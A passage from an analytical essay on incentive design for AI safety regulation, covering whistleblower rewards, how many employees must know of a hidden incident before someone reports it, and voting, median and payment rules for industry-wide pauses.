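An employee who confesses loses the bonus, so he isn't tempted by the amnesty. Employees who gain less from skipping the checks may need larger bonuses than before, but their employers still find prevention worthwhile.

In this example, amnesty raises the company's cost of tolerating misconduct by only 0.1%, because one engineer's sanction is tiny compared with the company's. The authority saves more by not having to audit companies whose employees have confessed.

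Angelucci and Han also consider employers that monitor their staff, and would partly reduce the company's sanction but punish the employee in full when the company reports first. Existing American and European schemes often protect employees in that situation. One argument for this protection, which Angelucci and Han take from work on price-fixing, is that protected employees will tell their managers what happened. Their model leaves this out because its employers find evidence by monitoring, and employees cannot hand it over. AI developers often depend on engineers to report problems, so punishing employees in full could leave managers knowing less.

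The model also assumes that innocent employees cannot make false confessions and that misconduct hurts the company. Angelucci and Han leave to future research the case of companies that profit from breaking the law. A developer that hides an incident to protect a launch falls into this category. The engineer who knows about the incident may have done nothing wrong, in which case she would not benefit from amnesty.

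### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

An innocent employee needs protection against retaliation, and perhaps a reward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. This suggests that rewards work, although health care differs from other industries in other ways.

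A reward based on the state AI fines would probably be too small. If the reward were a tenth of a $1 million fine, it would be $100,000. An engineer who thinks there is a 30% chance that she will lose $5 million in company shares by reporting has an expected loss of $1.5 million, more than the entire fine.

Larger rewards would attract false reports. If the reward is $2 million and the regulator believes 3% of invented stories, inventing one is worth $60,000 on average. A regulator that can prove 10% of invented stories were deliberate lies would need a penalty of at least $600,000 to offset that gain. A penalty that large might also deter honest employees who have seen only part of the evidence. Paying only for documents or log entries that an investigator can verify would be safer.

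Employees can also time their reports to their own advantage. Someone expecting to be fired might file a weak complaint so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. A reward tied to the fine could encourage employees to wait. In New York and Illinois, where later violations carry a higher maximum fine, an employee entitled to a tenth of the fine could get up to $100,000 for reporting the first hidden incident and up to $300,000 for the second. A reward that shrinks with each month of delay would reduce the incentive to wait.

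The state AI laws focus on protecting whistleblowers. Wilson Sonsini notes that employees in California can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. But California's main protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a suspicious log might have to rely on general employment law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions.

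In Illinois, large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it and give directors and officers a summary every quarter. An internal report does not reach the regulator, so it raises *p* only indirectly, by creating a dated record that the company knew about the problem. That record would make it harder for the company to claim later that it had only just found out. Employees covered by the law can also call the workplace hotline of the Attorney General, who can sue the developer.

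### Limiting who knows

A developer that fears whistleblowers can tell fewer people. Suppose each employee who knows about a hidden incident has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, and the authorities have no other way of finding out. If *n* people know, then

p = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| People who know | Chance that someone reports |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 7 | 30% |
| 50 | 92% |

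With the $100 million sanction and the $40 million pause, hiding the incident pays only if six or fewer people know about it. In practice, the chance that someone reports it may rise more slowly with the number of people who know, because colleagues may all fear the same manager or each wait for somebody else to speak up.

Internal secrecy also hurts the developer, since engineers cannot fix a fault they haven't heard about. But secrecy is hard to forbid, because companies have good reasons to restrict details of an unpatched vulnerability. A regulator could require developers to record who opened each serious alert and who joined the investigation. Auditors could then choose whom to interview from that list, without asking managers to suggest people, and could ask why a list was unusually short.

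## Joint decisions based on several developers' reports

So far, a developer's report has mostly affected what happens to that developer. If developers' reports jointly decide whether the whole industry pauses, one company can stop its rivals' work as well as its own. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Dario Amodei suggested on November 30, 2026, that Congress consider a 60-to-90-day wait before developers may use a new AI model to build the next one. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explains that any leading company could slow down alone, but competition discourages this, so the industry's proposals depend on companies acting together.

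Suppose first that the regulator has no evidence and makes no payments. It just asks developers which response they prefer and applies a fixed rule to their answers.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on strategy-proof rules for joint decisions. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) states it for rules that choose one of at least three options based on each participant's strict ranking of them. If participants can submit any strict ranking and every option can win, such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular participant always gets its first choice.

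The proof starts from a property called monotonicity. If an option wins and a developer then changes its ranking without moving that option below any it used to rank above, the option still wins. To see why, suppose the change made *y* win instead of *x*. The developer must have preferred *x* to *y* under its old ranking, or it would have gained by submitting the new one. It must prefer *y* to *x* under its new ranking, or it would gain by submitting the old one. So the change moved *x* below *y*, which contradicts our assumption.

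Call a group of developers decisive if an option wins whenever they all rank it first. Monotonicity implies that the whole industry is decisive, and the rest of the proof shrinks the group. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) calls this step group contraction. Suppose A and B are decisive together, and three developers submit these rankings:

| Developer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
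|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pause training | Pause releases | No pause |
| B | Pause releases | No pause | Pause training |
| C | No pause | Pause training | Pause releases |

"No pause" can't win. If it did, it would still win after A moved "pause releases" to the top of its list, because "no pause" was already last on that list. But A and B would then both rank "pause releases" first, so "pause releases" would have to win.

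If "pause training" wins, it wins even though B and C both prefer no pause to pausing training. A few similar steps then show that A alone is decisive for every option. If "pause releases" wins, it wins even though A and C both prefer pausing training to pausing releases, and the same steps show that B alone is decisive. Either way, one developer is a dictator. With more developers, we can repeat the argument until only one is left.

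The theorem concerns preferences over three or more outcomes when participants may rank them in any order, so it does not by itself rule out truthful incident reports. An incident report states a fact, which a regulator may be able to check, and the regulator can fine a developer for lying about it. The theorem also assumes far more varied preferences than developers are likely to have. (The earlier limit on unchecked reports from a single developer relied on the opposite assumption, that its ranking never changes.)

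Drawing lots doesn't help much. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) describes Gibbard's later result that every strategy-proof rule using chance is a lottery over rules in which either only one voter's ranking matters or only two options can win. If the rule must also be efficient, it has to pick a dictator at random. With three options, *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or almost never chooses one of the options.

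### Votes between two options

The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options. The regulator could fix the length of a pause at 60 days and order it if at least *q* developers vote for it. A developer that wants the pause can only make it less likely by voting against it, so voting honestly is best whatever the quota *q* is and however the others vote. With five developers, a quota of one lets any developer impose the pause, and a quota of five lets any developer block it.

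Splitting a choice between three options into two ballots does not preserve this property. For example, developers with the rankings in the table above might first choose by majority between pausing training and pausing releases, then vote on whether to adopt the winner or have no pause. If everyone votes honestly, "pause training" wins the first ballot with the support of A and C, then loses to "no pause", which B and C prefer and A ranks last. If A instead votes for pausing releases in the first ballot, that option wins both ballots, and A gets its second choice.

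### Choosing the length of a pause

Suppose each developer has an ideal length for the pause and, between two lengths on the same side of that ideal, prefers the closer one. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that choosing the median of the reported ideals is then strategy-proof, according to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023).

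Suppose five developers want pauses of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 13 weeks. The mean is 4 weeks and the median is 2. The table shows what happens when the developer that wants 1 week changes its report and the others tell the truth.

| Its report (weeks) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 4.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 3.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 4 |

Under the mean, it gains by reporting 0, because 3.8 weeks is closer to its ideal than 4. Under the median, reporting anything below 2 changes nothing, and reporting anything above 2 makes the pause longer. In general, a developer that wants a pause shorter or longer than the median can only move the median further from its ideal by misreporting, and the developer in the middle already has what it wants.

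The mean becomes much worse when every developer exploits it. If developers can report up to 52 weeks, the one that wants 13 weeks reports 52 and the others report 0. The pause then lasts 10.4 weeks, although four of the five wanted 4 weeks or less.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified the efficient strategy-proof rules that ask only for each developer's ideal and treat all developers equally. Each rule adds fixed ballots, one fewer than the number of developers, and takes the median of all the ballots. A regulator could use the fixed ballots to favour caution. If five developers want pauses of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 13 weeks, and the regulator adds one ballot at 0 and three at 52, the median is 4 weeks. This is the longest pause for which at least two developers want that length or more. Because the fixed ballots don't depend on the developers' reports, adding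 them doesn't give developers any new way to manipulate the result.

But a developer's preferences may not be single-peaked. Suppose the developer that wants 13 weeks needs all 13 to rebuild its safeguards, and would rather have no pause than a short one that interrupts its other work without giving it time to finish the rebuilding. It gets a useless pause of 2 weeks if it tells the truth, but it can lower the median to 1 week, which it prefers, by reporting 0.

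### Charging developers for the decisions they change

Votes and medians don't reflect how much each developer stands to gain or lose. Suppose a pause would cost developer A $5 million and B $2 million but be worth $8 million to C, perhaps because C needs time to repair a fault. A majority would reject the pause, although the three developers together would gain $1 million from it.

The economist Edward Clarke proposed a payment rule for such cases in 1971. The regulator asks each developer how much it values the pause, and orders the pause if the sum is positive. A developer pays only if its report changes the decision, and it pays what the others lose as a result.

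| Developer | Value of the pause ($ million) | Others' total | Decision without this developer | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | +6 | Pause | 0 |
| B | −2 | +3 | Pause | 0 |
| C | +8 | −7 | No pause | 7 |

C pays $7 million for a pause worth $8 million to it, so it gains $1 million. Claiming more than $8 million wouldn't change its payment, and if it claimed less than $7 million, the pause wouldn't happen. A could block the pause by claiming a loss of more than $6 million, but it would then have to pay $6 million to avoid a loss of $5 million. B would have to pay $3 million to block the pause and avoid a loss of $2 million. Each developer therefore does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report.

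The regulator can't give C's $7 million to A and B as compensation. If A and B split it equally, B would gain by claiming a loss of $2.9 million instead of $2 million. The pause would still go ahead, C would pay $7.9 million, and B's share would rise by $450,000.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that this budget problem is general. If developers can have any values, no scheme can be strategy-proof, always choose the option with the highest total value and always have payments that sum to zero. The proof for two developers uses Green and Laffont's result that any strategy-proof, efficient scheme must pay each developer an amount that depends only on the other's report, plus the other's reported value of the pause if the pause goes ahead (a negative value means a charge). Together, the payments therefore equal the total value of the decision, *S*, plus one amount set by A's report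 and another set by B's.

For payments to sum to zero, *S* must be the sum of a part that depends only on A's report and a part that depends only on B's. A change in A's report would then change *S* by the same amount whatever B reports, but it doesn't. Suppose A changes its report from −3 to +3. If B reports −3, *S* stays at 0, because the total never becomes positive. If B reports +3, *S* rises from 0 to 6.

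A would also leave a voluntary scheme of this kind, since it loses $5 million and gets nothing in return. Strategy-proofness also doesn't prevent developers from lying together. If A and B both claim to lose $10 million, the pause doesn't happen and neither pays, because either claim alone would have blocked it. Amodei has suggested that governments may need to give AI companies limited exemptions from antitrust law so they can cooperate on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Any meetings these exemptions allow would also give developers a chance to agree on false claims.

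### When one developer's signal matters to the others

Clarke's rule assumes that each developer knows what a pause is worth to it. But if developer A discovers a flaw in a training method that developer B also uses, how much a pause is worth to B depends on what A has found.

Only A knows the severity of the flaw, *s*. A pause is worth *s* to A and *s* − 8 to B, in millions of dollars, because B would have to delay a launch worth $8 million. The total value is 2*s* − 8, so the pause is worthwhile if *s* is at least 4.

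Suppose *s* is 5. The regulator calculates that the pause costs B $3 million, so A pays $3 million under Clarke's rule. If A reports a severity of 8, the regulator calculates that B loses nothing, and A gets the same pause for free. If *s* is 3, the pause would do more harm than good, because it is worth $3 million to A and costs B $5 million, but A can still get it for free by reporting 8. The payment fails to deter this because A's report now determines the regulator's estimate of B's loss.

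The regulator can fix this by charging A for B's loss at the lowest severity that justifies a pause. Here that severity is 4, where B loses $4 million, so A pays $4 million for a pause if it reports any severity above 4. A's net gain from the pause is then (*s* − 4) million dollars, so A wants a pause exactly when *s* is above 4.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, show when this works if each developer's information is a single number. The options whose value to a developer rises fastest with its signal must also be the ones whose total value rises fastest. The regulator can set the payments without knowing how likely different signals are. But honesty is only ex post incentive compatible, meaning it is guaranteed to be a developer's best choice only if the others report honestly. If B also had a signal and lied about it, the regulator could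 charge A too much, a problem that *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) describes in auctions.

The condition can fail when a pause helps a developer by hurting its rivals. Suppose *s* now measures how much A could catch up with its rivals during a pause. The pause is worth *s* to A and 10 − 2*s* to everyone else, so its total value, 10 − *s*, is positive only if *s* is below 10. If A would pay the regulator's price for a pause when *s* is 5, it would also pay when *s* is 15. No price can therefore produce the beneficial pause when *s* is 5 and also prevent the harmful one when *s* is 15.

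### Signals with several parts

A developer usually learns more than one thing about its system. Suppose the regulator will restrict either hacking features or biology features throughout the industry. A's tests give a severity of *x* for hacking and *y* for biology. Restricting hacking features is worth *x* to A and 3*x* to the others, for a total of 4*x*. Restricting biology features is worth *y* to A and *y* to the others, for a total of 2*y*.

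| Hacking severity *x* | Biology severity *y* | Total if hacking restricted | Total if biology restricted | Better option | A's own preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 | Hacking | Biology, by 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Biology | Biology, by 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8 | 5 | Hacking | Biology, by 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | Biology | Biology, by 0.5 |

The regulator can attach a payment to each restriction, but A's payment can't otherwise depend on A's report. If it did, A would choose whichever report earned it the most for the restriction it wanted. In the first two rows, A prefers the biology restriction by the same amount, but the regulator wants different decisions. A will report truthfully in both cases only if the regulator pays A exactly $1 million more for the hacking restriction, which makes A indifferent between the two restrictions. The last two rows require a difference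 of exactly $500,000. The regulator can't offer both differences, so no set of payments leads to the better decision in all four cases.

Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that, in general, a scheme can be efficient and truthful only if the relative weight of the two signals is the same for the developer as for everyone together. In the example, A weighs *x* and *y* equally, but for the industry as a whole *x* counts twice as much as *y*. The weights match if each signal affects only the developer that has it, or if it affects every developer equally. Otherwise they match only by coincidence, and the slightest change in any of them breaks the match. The result doesn't depend on the budget problem, since it holds even when the regulator can pay out or collect as much as it likes. It also applies to the weaker Bayesian form of truthfulness. But Jehiel and Moldovanu assume that developers' signals are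 independent, and they suspect that more would be possible if the signals were correlated, as with the bets described earlier.

*The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) shows that when participants' signals have several parts and affect other participants' values, the only deterministic rules that make truthful reporting ex post incentive compatible are generically constant, even with payments. A constant rule gives the same decision whatever participants report. "Generically" means that exceptions require special combinations of values that a small change would destroy. Settling for a merely sensible decision therefore doesn't help a regulator that has to meet this standard.

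The reason is that on the boundary between signals that lead to a pause and signals that don't, any developer whose report could tip the decision has to be indifferent between pausing and not pausing, once its payment is counted. Otherwise it would lie when its signal was near the boundary. If two developers can both tip the decision, both have to be indifferent at every point on the boundary. With one-part signals, the regulator can achieve this by adjusting the payments along the boundary. With more parts, there are too many points at which to make both indifferent, because each developer's payment can depend only on the decision and the other's report.

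### Joint decisions without payments

Without payments, even one-part signals cause problems. *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers* (Feng, Niemeyer and Wu, 2023) gives an example in which two participants choose between a safe option and a risky one. The example also applies to two developers deciding whether to pause. Each developer has a signal between −1 and 1, and values the pause at its own signal plus half of the other's.

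| Signal of A | Signal of B | Value of the pause to A | Value of the pause to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

Only B's signal differs between the first two rows, and B wants the pause in both. If the rule ordered a pause in only one, B would send the report that produced it, so the decision must be the same in both. Only A's signal differs between the last two rows, and A opposes the pause in both, so the decision must be the same there too. The decision must therefore be the same when a danger makes both developers want a pause as when neither wants one. Feng and colleagues extend this argument to every combination of signals and conclude that only a constant rule is ex post incentive compatible.

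A rule that pauses only when both developers would benefit fails for this reason. In the second row, B can exaggerate its signal to 0.8, so that A wrongly appears to benefit too. Dictatorship, which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem permits, also fails, because a dictator that decides on its own signal would sometimes change its mind after learning what the others know.

The result holds even when the developers' interests differ only slightly. If each developer gave the other's signal no weight, a unanimity rule would work, and if each gave it as much weight as its own, the two would always agree. For any weight in between, only a constant rule works. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026. That agreement would not be enough to avoid the result, because the companies could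 still disagree about whether a particular finding justified a pause.

Payments can align the developers' interests when each signal has only one part. In the example, the regulator could pay each developer half the other's signal whenever it orders a pause. With signals of −0.2 and 0.8, A receives 0.4 and B pays 0.1, so the pause is worth 0.6 to each of them. Both then want a pause exactly when the sum of the signals is positive, and neither has a reason to lie. But the regulator always pays out more than it collects, in this case by 0.3, which is half the sum of the signals.

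### Ways around the impossibility

These results also assume that signals vary continuously. If developers know only whether a test came out well or badly, a sensible rule can still give them no reason to lie. Suppose a bad result gives a signal of 0.5 and a good result gives −0.5, and the regulator pauses when both signals are positive. When the signals differ, the developer with the good result opposes the pause and can prevent it by telling the truth, while the developer with the bad result can't cause a pause by lying. A form with only two boxes doesn't create this situation if developers know more than the form asks, because they will use that knowledge to decide which box to tick.

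Choosing at random helps if there is a third option that nobody wants. Feng and colleagues add an option worth −1 to both participants and construct a lottery over all three. Extreme reports raise the probability of the bad option, which works much like the penalty in the Brier score. With signals of −0.2 and 0.8, the lottery selects the pause 47% of the time and the bad option 5% of the time. A regulator would find it hard to explain why it sometimes chose an option that harms everyone.

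Bikhchandani replied that the 2006 paper's result depends on participants caring about what others receive. For private goods, where each participant cares only about its own allocation, useful truthful mechanisms exist even when each participant's private information has several parts. An industry-wide pause isn't a private good. Separate permits for each developer would be closer to one, but competitors care about each other's permits.

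Another response is to require something weaker than ex post incentive compatibility. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) requires honesty to be best only given what the mechanism reveals, and gives an example in which this weaker standard avoids the impossibility. If a regulator announced the decision but kept the reports secret, fewer developers would learn something that made them regret an honest report. *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Yamashita and Zhu) finds a justification for the stricter standard in auctions where others' information affects how strongly participants want something but not which outcomes they prefer. The example in the table above does not meet that condition, because B's signal changes which outcome A prefers.

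Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, set a stricter standard, under which telling the truth must be a developer's best choice whatever the others know and whatever they report. This standard is the closest to strategy-proofness as defined at the start. With payments, some rules meet it in a broad class of cases. Higher signals must lead to higher options, and the rule must treat certain "entangled" signals identically, so it can use only some of what developers know.

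All of these results require that no developer gain anything by lying. A regulator that can sometimes prove a report false only needs to keep the gain from lying below the expected fine.

### False alarms against rivals

A developer may want a pause because the pause would hurt its rivals. Suppose five developers use the same training method, and the regulator orders a 60-day pause if at least *q* of them report a dangerous flaw in it. Developer E has found no flaw. The pause would cost E $10 million but save it $30 million in sales by delaying rival products, for a net gain of $20 million. Each rival would lose $50 million.

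The other four report honestly, and their tests make independent errors. Each has an 80% chance of finding a flaw if there is one and a 10% chance of reporting one if there is none. E's false alarm changes the decision only if exactly *q* − 1 of the others report danger. The last column covers the case where the flaw is real and E also reports danger.

| Quota | Chance that E's false alarm causes the pause | E's average gain | Chance of a pause if the flaw is real |
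|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | $13.1 million | 100% |
| 2 | 29% | $5.8 million | 99.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | $970,000 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.4% | $72,000 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.01% | $2,000 | 41% |

A quota of three removes most of E's influence with few extra missed dangers. It doesn't make E honest, because E still gains a little by lying. This is consistent with the earlier claim that quotas are strategy-proof, because that claim treats answers as votes. E wants the pause, so its answer is sincere as a vote, but it is a lie here because the form is for reporting danger.

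A higher quota reduces the fine needed to deter the lie. If the regulator can prove one false alarm in ten, it needs a fine of about $131 million to deter E at a quota of one, but less than $10 million at a quota of three. The fine would have to apply only to alarms that the developer knew were false, or honest developers would be fined for their tests' mistakes.

The quota should also exceed the number of developers that would benefit from a false alarm. If two of the five would benefit and both report danger, one honest mistake among the other three is enough to meet a quota of three. The chance of a needless pause is then 27%. A quota of four reduces it to 2.8%.

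But developers that want to hide a danger benefit from a high quota, and a flaw that only one developer can detect will never meet a quota of three. The regulator could respond to a single report with an inspection and reserve the industry-wide pause for three. An inspection harms rivals much less than a pause, so E would gain little from a false alarm, while a single honest warning would still lead to an inspection.

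Suspicion about motives is already part of the debate. Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture". He argued that big labs can absorb their fixed costs while smaller companies cannot. A regulator can't dismiss a warning just because the developer that gave it would benefit from the response, since E would also benefit if the danger were real. But it could estimate what a pause would cost each developer and more closely examine warnings from those that would gain.

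It could also require a developer that raises an alarm to pause its own work during the inspection. If E loses its $10 million evenly over 60 days, a two-week pause costs it about $2.3 million. That is more than E gains from a false alarm at a quota of three, but less than it gains at a quota of two.

Anthropic voluntarily accepted a cost of this kind when, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that smaller-scale research was continuing, which offsets part of the cost. A company that stops its own work gives stronger evidence of concern than one that only asks for everyone to stop. But if the regulator made such a pause compulsory for anyone who raised an alarm, a developer that had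 found a real danger would face the same $2.3 million cost and might let someone else report it.
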